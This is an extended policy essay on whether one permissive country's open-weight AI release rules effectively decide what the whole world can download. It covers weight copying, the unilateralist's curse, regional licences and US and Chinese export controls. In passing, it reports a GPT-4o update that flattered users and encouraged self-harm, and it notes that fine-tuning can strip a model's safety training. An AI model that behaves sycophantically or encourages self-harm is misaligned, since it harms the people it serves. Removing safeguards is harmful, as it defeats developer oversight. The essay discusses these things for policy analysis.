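# Open-weight AI release as one country's decision for the whole world

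## What does publishing a model's weights make irreversible?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces. A developer starts with arbitrary values, runs a vast quantity of text or images through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the values to improve the outputs. The result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer for anything.

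Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Files also cross borders easily, so if one capable country allows its developers to publish weights, people everywhere can obtain them, whatever their own governments would have preferred. Some therefore argue that the most lenient rule among the capable countries determines what is available in all of them. But publication does not end every form of control or make every model accessible to everyone.

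### The file and what comes with it

The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fit on one portable hard drive. Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are used to produce any one fragment of text. The company publishes them in a compressed format of roughly four bits each, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes on release day, 27 July 2026. In November the company published a successor of the same size, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

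With a closed model, the weights never leave the developer's control. Users type into an app, or their programs send requests to the developer's servers through an interface called an API, and only the answers come back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. At the lowest, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three allow use through an app, through an API, and through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes. These four levels all count as closed. At the fifth level, users can download the weights. The sixth adds the training data and code, with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

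An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one, though people often use the terms as synonyms. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, adopted one for AI in 2024. According to InfoQ (2024), it requires the complete training code and a detailed description of the training data as well as the weights. Kimi K3 would not meet this definition, because NVIDIA's page on the model lists the size, collection method and labelling of the training data as undisclosed, and Moonshot wrote the licence itself.

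The distinction matters much less here than it does to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model from scratch, because a person with the weights can run and alter the model without seeing the training data. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as more important for governments to watch than the label or the licence.

### How copies spread

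Most copies start from Hugging Face, an American platform where anyone can download model files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models there and found 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. This count is only a rough guide to how widely the models are copied and used. It includes every request to the file server, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate it. But it leaves out downloads from other platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope, and a company may download a model once and then serve many customers from its own machines. Nobody knows how many working copies of a popular model exist or where they are, and a recall would require knowing both.

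Anyone with a copy can also upload it again. About a week after Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3*, the files were also on Hugging Face under another user's account. Peer-to-peer systems such as BitTorrent have no central server to switch off, because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others.

Meta could not recall the weights of its LLaMA language model after they leaked in 2023. When it announced the model that February, it offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within days, a member of the forum 4chan posted a torrent of the model, as Vice reported in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and CyberScoop soon found it available through a variety of torrents. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one repository went offline, but the requests did not remove the copies people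 had already downloaded. That June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (quoted by Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

LLaMA's weights spread even though Meta had not decided to publish them. Copying cannot be undone, whether or not anyone authorised it, so the same would be true of stolen weights. As of December 2025, though, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Developers chose to release almost all the strong models in circulation, and a government can regulate that choice.

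Deleting the original model also leaves its modified copies in place. Users fine-tune a model for a new task, compress it by storing each number less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines, attach a small file of extra weights, or merge it with another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the resulting family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A single IBM language model had 146 documented descendants, and the map can only include those whose parentage somebody recorded. In the download data of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

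### What the developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. To fix the same fault there, OpenAI would have had to publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

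Lists of what a developer loses by releasing a model's weights differ little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper that opposes open release of the most capable models, gives largely the same list as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table combines the two lists and adds points from Casper and colleagues.

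| Control | While the model is closed | Once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | Every request passes through the developer's servers | Lost for every downloaded copy; only indirect signs remain |
| Limiting or blocking users | Identity checks, usage limits, account bans | Lost; a copy runs for whoever has it |
| Filtering requests and answers | The filter runs on the server, out of users' reach | The developer can supply a filter; the user can switch it off |
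| Repairing a safeguard | One update reaches everyone | The developer can publish a fix; nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer shuts the service down | The developer can delete its own page; existing copies still work |

The indirect signs in the first row are of some use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers watch for abuse of comparable closed models, on the assumption that people misuse downloaded ones in similar ways, and that they examine the modified versions people post in public. Developers can also build in a watermark or "fingerprint" to trace models derived from theirs. These marks are harder to keep intact when the user has the weights, and neither monitoring nor tracing lets a developer stop anyone from misusing the model.

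The right-hand column describes downloaded copies, but many people never download one. Moonshot sells access to its Kimi models through its own app and API, where it can still ban a customer. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that hosting companies outside China, including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, had K3 ready to run on the day it came out. Each host can monitor and refuse its own customers, but a customer turned away by one can try the next. Neither Moonshot nor the hosts can monitor or cut off someone who runs the model on private machines, but Moonshot still has full control over whether to publish its next model.

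Only some safeguards are part of a model's published weights. A filter is separate software around the model, so a user who runs a copy at home can leave it out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort, and that a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless.

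The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives ten times as much protection against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. How much these protections matter depends on what the model can do without them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harm and reported that they still did not reach the level of ability it classes as high-risk. Losing the controls in the table matters little if a model is weak. AISI reserves the phrase "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous capabilities, but the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months.

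### Who can run the file

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from access to it, because a model may be free to download but unusable for most of the people who download it. Kimi K3 is an example. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its setup guide, *Kimi K3*, lists a minimum of eight NVIDIA GB300 data-centre chips, and several machines if the model is to serve real traffic. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 chips or more. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, calculates that it would take about 25 Mac minis, each with the maximum 64 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the weights, and that the connections between them would be too slow to run the model at a useful speed.

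These figures are for comfortable operation, and people make do with less. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes K3 running on sixteen chips of an older generation, a quarter of the number Moonshot recommends. Solaiman and colleagues put the price at roughly $32,000 a chip in early 2025, so sixteen would cost about half a million dollars before servers and electricity. A private person will not spend that, but a mid-sized company or any government could, and everyone else can rent the hardware. Buyers need not use NVIDIA chips either, since Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own.

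Some smaller models, however, can run on a personal computer. When DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published its R1 model in January 2025, it also released "distilled" versions, which are small models trained on the outputs of the large one. A single Mac mini can run some of these without an internet connection. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads.

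For now, the models that anyone can run privately on their own hardware are the less capable ones. A person of ordinary means who wants to use the strongest models must usually go through a host that can see the traffic. This provides real protection, but I would not rely on it for long, because compression keeps reducing the hardware a model needs, and people who download a model too large to run this year can keep the file until they have better hardware.

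### What users gain

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that set open-weight models apart. Two are losses for the developer, who can no longer take back access or monitor use. The other three, broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run and adapt a model locally, are the reasons people want open weights.

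The clearest benefit is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient or client records to anyone else. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 in fees on either of two closed models from Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got as far as the older Anthropic model, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Adaptation matters most where the big companies see no market. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so speakers of a minority language will rarely get one of their own, but a small team can fine-tune an existing open-weight model for them.

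Researchers, including those who work on safety, need the weights for work that an API does not allow, such as studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. AISI warns about open release but has a team that depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights distribute power and reduce the number of single points of failure.

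Independence from the provider is the benefit of open weights most closely tied to their danger. A company that builds its product on a closed model depends on a developer that can change the model, raise the price or shut it down. With its own copy of the weights, the company can run the same version for as long as it likes, because no one can recall them. No release rule can preserve this independence for a hospital while denying it to a criminal who downloaded the same file.

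A rule can distinguish between models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep these benefits by leaving weights open below the frontier and closing them only for the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Governments differ on that, and published weights also reach countries whose governments would accept less risk.

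## Why would the most permissive country's rule decide for everyone?

An American ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, according to the AI reporter Tony Peng. Bad actors abroad could still download the files, because people share published weights "globally in minutes". MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng in order to disagree, but others make much the same claim. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) records it as a slogan, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions in any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain files that are so easy to copy across borders. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs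 a New Theory* argues that if Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, China would probably advance just as fast, and the world would build on Chinese models instead.

The argument can support either side, though most people who make it oppose restrictions. If one lenient country can undo the caution of all the others, a government may decide that caution is pointless or that it needs an agreement with the lenient country. Just Security calls for the United States to keep competing in open models. Gomes wants safeguards built into chips and overseen by an international body like the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

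### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Once a developer in one country publishes a model's weights, people in every country can obtain them, and no government can reverse this.
2. A release of a model with a given ability happens if at least one country has a developer that is able to release it, willing to release it and allowed to.
3. At least one country has such a developer.
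4. Therefore people everywhere can obtain a model with that ability, whatever the other countries' rules are.

Among the countries whose developers are able and willing, then, the most lenient rule governs availability.

A single developer has to meet all three conditions. Özcan and colleagues recount that in early 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models that were very good at writing software. OpenAI kept its model closed, while DeepSeek published the weights. Neither government had stopped either company, so they acted differently because they wanted different things. DeepSeek's release alone was enough to make that level of ability available everywhere.

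Few countries have a developer that can release a leading model. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the chips AI models run on. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most countries could therefore repeal all their AI rules without affecting what the world can download. A permissive rule in a country with no capable developer matters only if developers move there. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned Washington in a July 2026 open letter that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

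The most permissive country can also change its rule. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes the American and Chinese governments as preparing to restrict open-weight models, and reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new ones. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese policy is moving towards free release of basic models, security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). If Beijing did stop the open release of its top-tier models, a different country would become the most permissive capable one. It would have weaker models to publish, but the same argument would apply to its rule.

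### How much time a ban gains

In practice, a ban may only postpone a model's release, not prevent it. Let T(j) be the date on which developers in country j would publish a model with a given capability if their government let them. The world gets the capability on the earliest T(j). A ban in one country removes that country's date from the list. The ban therefore delays the world's access only if that country would have been first, and the delay lasts until the next country's date.

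Suppose an American developer would publish a capability in January, a Chinese developer would publish an equivalent in June, and a French developer would follow the next January.

| Who bans release | When the world gets the capability | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| The United States alone | June | 5 months |
| China alone | January | None |
| Both | The following January | 12 months |

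A Chinese ban gains seven months if the United States also has a ban, and nothing otherwise. Valuing each country's ban separately and adding up the results would therefore be a mistake. If American and Chinese developers were both going to publish in January, each government could truthfully say that its own ban would achieve nothing, even though the two bans together would gain a year.

A real case comes close to the zero in the table. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that two Chinese open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. On that measure, an American ban on gpt-oss-120b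 would have delayed nothing. Chinese models have not fallen behind since. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, among them Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. For now, China's rule is the one that could delay the strongest open-weight releases.

The formula is harder to apply when nobody knows the release dates in advance. Suppose a country's developers have a one in five chance of being first, and would be five months ahead if they were. A ban there would still delay the first release by one month on average. A ban in one country can also change the release date in another. Chinese developers may learn from published American weights, in which case an American ban would push the Chinese release past June and delay the first release by more than five months. They may instead hurry to win the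 users whom American developers can no longer serve, which would make the delay shorter than five months.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner objects to making the main goal keeping dangerous AI from spreading, especially for longer than a couple of years. That objection is compatible with wanting a five-month delay for a specific purpose, such as fixing software before attackers get a model that can find its flaws. Alexander estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months and counts that lead as time for warning and preparation.

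### The unilateralist's curse

A country may be the most permissive because it has judged the risk correctly and the others are too timid, but there is a statistical reason to suspect that it has made a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement. In one of the paper's examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all twenty.

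The most optimistic actor decides for the group, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues call the version where one actor decides for a group the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of n actors has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial and going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1, a single actor makes the mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it rises to about 41% with five actors and about 65% with ten, even though each actor's own chance of error is still 10%.

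In the full model, p depends on how harmful the step is, and the curse is most likely to occur when the harm is smallest. Each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, and the actor proceeds if the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly proceeding, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about 50%. If the step is only very slightly harmful, each actor is wrong nearly half the time, and the chance that at least one of five proceeds is about 97%.

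In the case of open weights, every capable developer is an actor if the law leaves the choice to developers. A national rule replaces their separate decisions with one, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem then arises among countries, because "the nation that evaluates the initiative most positively is most likely to allow it". National rules do reduce the number of actors, though. If only two governments have developers that could publish a leading model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly permitting it, there is a 19% chance that at least one does.

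#### Shared evidence and pressure

The formula also assumes that the actors err independently, but governments do not. They read many of the same test results, and the International AI Safety Report exists partly to give them a common body of evidence. If five governments always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one of them was wrong would be 10% rather than 41%.

Pooling helps even more when each government knows something the others do not, because their errors partly cancel out. In the model with a true value of −1, if five actors decide separately, the chance that at least one mistakenly goes ahead is about 58%. If they act on the average of their estimates, the chance is just over 1%. That is the best case. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after a full briefing, and that sharing information is sometimes dangerous in itself, which is plausible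 for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

Alexander expects the first damaging attacks with open-weight models to make governments panic and ban such models. Several governments might do so at once, since the same attack would be evidence for all of them, but their bans could not recall the models already published.

Governments can also pressure one another. If the threat of sanctions halved each actor's chance of going ahead from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of five did so would fall from 41% to about 23%. Uren reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese AI companies. Moonshot AI still published the weights of Kimi K3 a few days later. But this was a poor test of whether pressure can prevent a release, because the US was accusing Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of American ones.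 Pressure can also encourage release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* mentions competitive and geopolitical pressures that discourage any single developer from holding back.

An actor that knows about the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone. It should estimate what the release would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above zero, one of two actors if its estimate is above 0.54, and one of four if its estimate is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly criticizes people for treating the curse as a problem for any group of actors, when it affects only those who fail to allow for it.

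#### When a country gains from release

The argument so far assumes that the actors want the same thing. But a government may favour a release because it expects its own companies to profit while other countries bear much of the risk. That government has not misjudged anything, so more evidence will not change its mind, and it has no reason to raise its threshold. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this situation for the climate and named it the "free driver" problem. Cooling the planet with aerosols may be so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Weitzman's remedy is to require a supermajority vote for cooling. In his model this produces the best outcome for the group as a whole, but somebody would have to enforce the vote. Other countries could also, in principle, counteract the cooling, whereas no one can counteract a release by publishing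 something else.

#### When release does good

The unilateralist's curse is a problem only when the release is harmful. If the release is beneficial, the same arithmetic makes it less likely that excessive caution will block it. Suppose each of five governments has only a 60% chance of recognising that a release would do good. The chance that at least one permits it is about 99%, and one permission is enough. Bostrom and colleagues say that their model shows no problem for beneficial steps. Someone who thinks most open-weight releases have been good for the world can accept the mathematics and be glad that the most permissive country decides.

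*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this point by citing a concession from Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and that a rule of deferring to the group might have done net harm in the past. They reply that people remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective. Neither reply settles the case of open weights. The formula gives the chance that somebody releases a model, but whether the release would do more harm than good depends on that particular model.

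### Restraint as a weakest-link good

Economists use similar formulas for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. In the standard theory, the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studies two alternatives, a weakest-link rule, under which the amount equals the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it equals the largest. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies the same distinction to states. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating polio depends on the countries that do the least.

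Open weights fit both rules, depending on the goal. Release is a best-shot good for someone who wants a capable model to be freely available, since one developer can supply the world. But if the goal is to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, restraint is a weakest-link good. Each capable country contributes the time its developers wait before releasing, and the shortest wait determines how long the capability stays out of circulation, as in the first-release formula.

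Hirshleifer's main result seems encouraging for restraint. Compared with the standard case, people underprovide weakest-link goods less and best-shot goods more. Under a weakest-link rule, nobody can leave the work to others, because whoever does less than the rest lowers the amount everyone gets, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

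But the incentive works only on governments that want the good. A government that sees little danger in a model, or a lot of money in publishing it, may not want restraint, and other countries cannot make up for this by waiting longer. Polio is easier in this respect because the country with the lowest vaccination rate usually lacks money or security, and richer countries can help with both. A country that publishes a leading AI model already has the means, so the others would have to persuade it. Barrett discusses agreements on what states ought not to do in a chapter titled "Mutual restraint", separate from the one on weakest links.

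The weakest-link rule also explains why the argument can be self-fulfilling. No country has a reason to delay longer than the country that delays least. If Chinese developers are certain to publish in January, American developers who wait until June lose users and delay nothing, so they may as well publish in January too. Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. But a ban in one country can also give the other a reason to adopt one. In the invented example above, a Chinese ban delays release by seven months once the United States has a ban. Two governments that both want a delay could each have good reason to hold back, if each trusts the other to do the same.

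### Having the file and being allowed to use it

The most permissive country's rule determines whether people can get a model, but it does not make the model legal to use elsewhere. Suppose one country bans a model that a developer in another country has published. A hospital in the first country could download the file in an afternoon, but it will probably obey the ban because it answers to regulators, insurers and lawyers, while a criminal gang will ignore it. The foreign rule therefore decides only for people who disobey their own country's law, which is why Peng thinks a ban would hit the wrong people.

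MacCarthy answers that most prohibitions leave only lawbreakers with what is banned, yet governments still prohibit guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. MacCarthy wants the American government to test open-weight models as it tests closed ones and to ban those that fail. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. Lawbreakers would also have trouble, in MacCarthy's view, because they would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and American law can reach both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

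MacCarthy's case is strongest for models as large as Kimi K3, since few criminals own the hardware to run one. It is much weaker for models that fit on a personal computer, since anyone who already has the file can run it without a platform or a cloud. Copyright is the closest of MacCarthy's comparisons to model weights, because it also concerns files that people can copy for free. It is not very reassuring, because copyright law keeps most businesses from infringing but has never made pirated films hard to find.

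How much a national ban helps depends on the harm. If thousands of careless or mildly malicious people might misuse a model, a ban that makes it inconvenient to obtain could prevent a good deal of harm. If a single determined group could cause a catastrophe, it matters far more whether the model is available anywhere, and that still depends on the most permissive country's rule. MacCarthy concedes this about people outside the United States. American law cannot easily reach foreign companies, customers and data centres, and MacCarthy's proposed remedy is cooperation with China.

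## Can a licence or an export rule keep published weights inside a border?

MacCarthy's ban would apply in the country that wants to keep a model out. A limit could instead come from the developer that publishes the weights or from its government. Some developers have written licences that exclude whole regions. Governments have export controls, which require permission before listed goods, software or technology are sent to foreign countries or persons. In 2026 both the United States and China applied theirs to AI models.

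### Licences that exclude places

When Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025, it withheld the right to use them from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction is in the usage policy that accompanies the licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, reproduces. It covers multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and exempts people who only use a product containing such a model.

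That exception is large. Meta confirms on its developer site that a company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal models and distribute it inside the EU. A Californian start-up could sell a Llama-based tool for sorting photographs to a newspaper in Berlin, but a Berlin start-up could not build one under the licence. The clause does not cover text-only models. When the Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked about the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta replied that the model was text-only.

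Tencent, the Chinese internet company, restricts use by place instead of by person. The licence for its HunyuanVideo model, released in December 2024, grants rights only in a "Territory" covering the whole world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and nobody may use the model or its outputs outside it. The two licences therefore exclude different people. A French hobbyist visiting New York may run HunyuanVideo there but has no right to use Llama 4. An American company's Paris office may use Llama 4 but not HunyuanVideo.

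Neither licence changes the file, so a European who has the weights can run them just as an American can. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover the use and sue. It might not win, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which no human wrote.

Meta added a practical obstacle when it released Llama 3.2 in 2024. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* noted that the models' Hugging Face pages carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. But such a block applies only to the page it is placed on. Anyone outside the EU can upload the file again elsewhere, as a user did with Kimi K3, and a European may be able to reach the original page through a connection that appears to come from outside the EU.

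Nobody seems to have measured whether these exclusions reduced European use, and download counts are too rough to tell us. The clauses have probably had the most effect on established companies, whose lawyers read licences, and the least on hobbyists and criminals. Meta probably meant the clause to limit its own duties under European law rather than to keep the technology out of Europe, since it lets foreign companies sell products built on it there.

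ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that in July 2026 Meta dropped its EU ban on multimodal models from the terms of its API. If Meta restored the ban, it could enforce it by refusing requests from Europe, because it runs the API itself. It cannot do that for downloaded copies.

### What American export law leaves out

A government has stronger powers than a licensor because it can fine or imprison people who break its rules. The US Export Administration Regulations cover a wide range of goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence from the Commerce Department to send these abroad, or even to share technology with a foreign national inside the country.

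However, the regulations do not apply to most information and software that is already "published". Software or technology counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and the regulations list posting on a public website as one way to publish. One reason for the exclusion is that a licence is meant to let officials keep an item from particular buyers, which they cannot do if those buyers can download it. Another is that the US Constitution protects publication as speech, a protection that developers of encryption software relied on in the 1990s.

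The export regulations apply to model weights while the file is on the developer's private server, but not after the developer posts it on Hugging Face. Oddly, a company that sent its weights privately to one customer in a sanctioned country could be committing a crime, while a company that posted them for everyone, including that customer, generally would not be.

The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it wrote the first American export control on model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted open-weight models of any size, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

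With that last exemption, the administration came close to writing the most-permissive-country argument into law. The controls would have covered only closed models stronger than the best open-weight model in the world, wherever it came from. If a Chinese developer had published a model stronger than some American closed models, American developers could have exported those closed models without a licence, since withholding them would no longer have kept that level of ability from anyone.

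In May 2025, soon after the administration that issued the rule left office, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### The June 2026 directive

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the same department used export law to direct Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both of them closed. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It describes the directive as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model and not just to the chips that train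 it.

According to Fortune (2026), the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for every customer late that night, within hours of the order. The department ended the directive on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. This removed the legal bar to foreign access.

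#### The legal dispute

The government did not publish its reasons or say which law it was using. According to Just Security, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many of these "is informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one that covered every foreign national.

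Khawam also raises the more basic question of whether using a hosted model is an export at all. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's server, an answer comes back and the weights stay on the server. To call this an export, the department would have to argue that the answers are controlled technology, or that being able to use the model amounts to receiving it. Either argument would apply far beyond AI, because American companies sell all kinds of software to foreigners as an online service.

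Anthropic also disputed the facts, saying that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and mentioned speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The withdrawal of the directive did not settle whether the department had the power to issue it.

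#### What the directive could reach

Whatever its legal merits, the directive to Anthropic was enough to take two models away from everyone in the world, because every copy that customers could use was on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 a week earlier, the same directive would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left everyone else's copies running.

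Customers who lost access had alternatives almost at once. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the very permissive MIT licence and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware regardless of borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls".

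Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. They are surely right about the advertising, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so it would have released the model soon anyway. The model also could not fully replace the newest American models, since it had matched only the older Anthropic model in AISI's simulated cyberattack.

Their larger claim is that the directive led foreign governments and businesses to distrust American closed models. They cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of this growth must have come before the directive, which was less than three weeks old when they wrote. Customers therefore already had an alternative, but the figures cannot show how many left because of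 the directive.

### China's Announcement No. 48

Four months later China proposed export controls that treat the same activities in almost the opposite way. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology and may not export a prohibited one at all.

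#### Which models the draft would restrict

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the criteria in the draft. It would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its abilities place it among the top ten models in the world.

The first threshold is the same as in the American rule of 2025. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 all pass the second. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, falls short of the second, but it would meet the third because 荣 counts it among the global top ten. A developer could avoid the size test by building a smaller model, but that model would still meet the ranking test if it performed well enough to reach the top ten.

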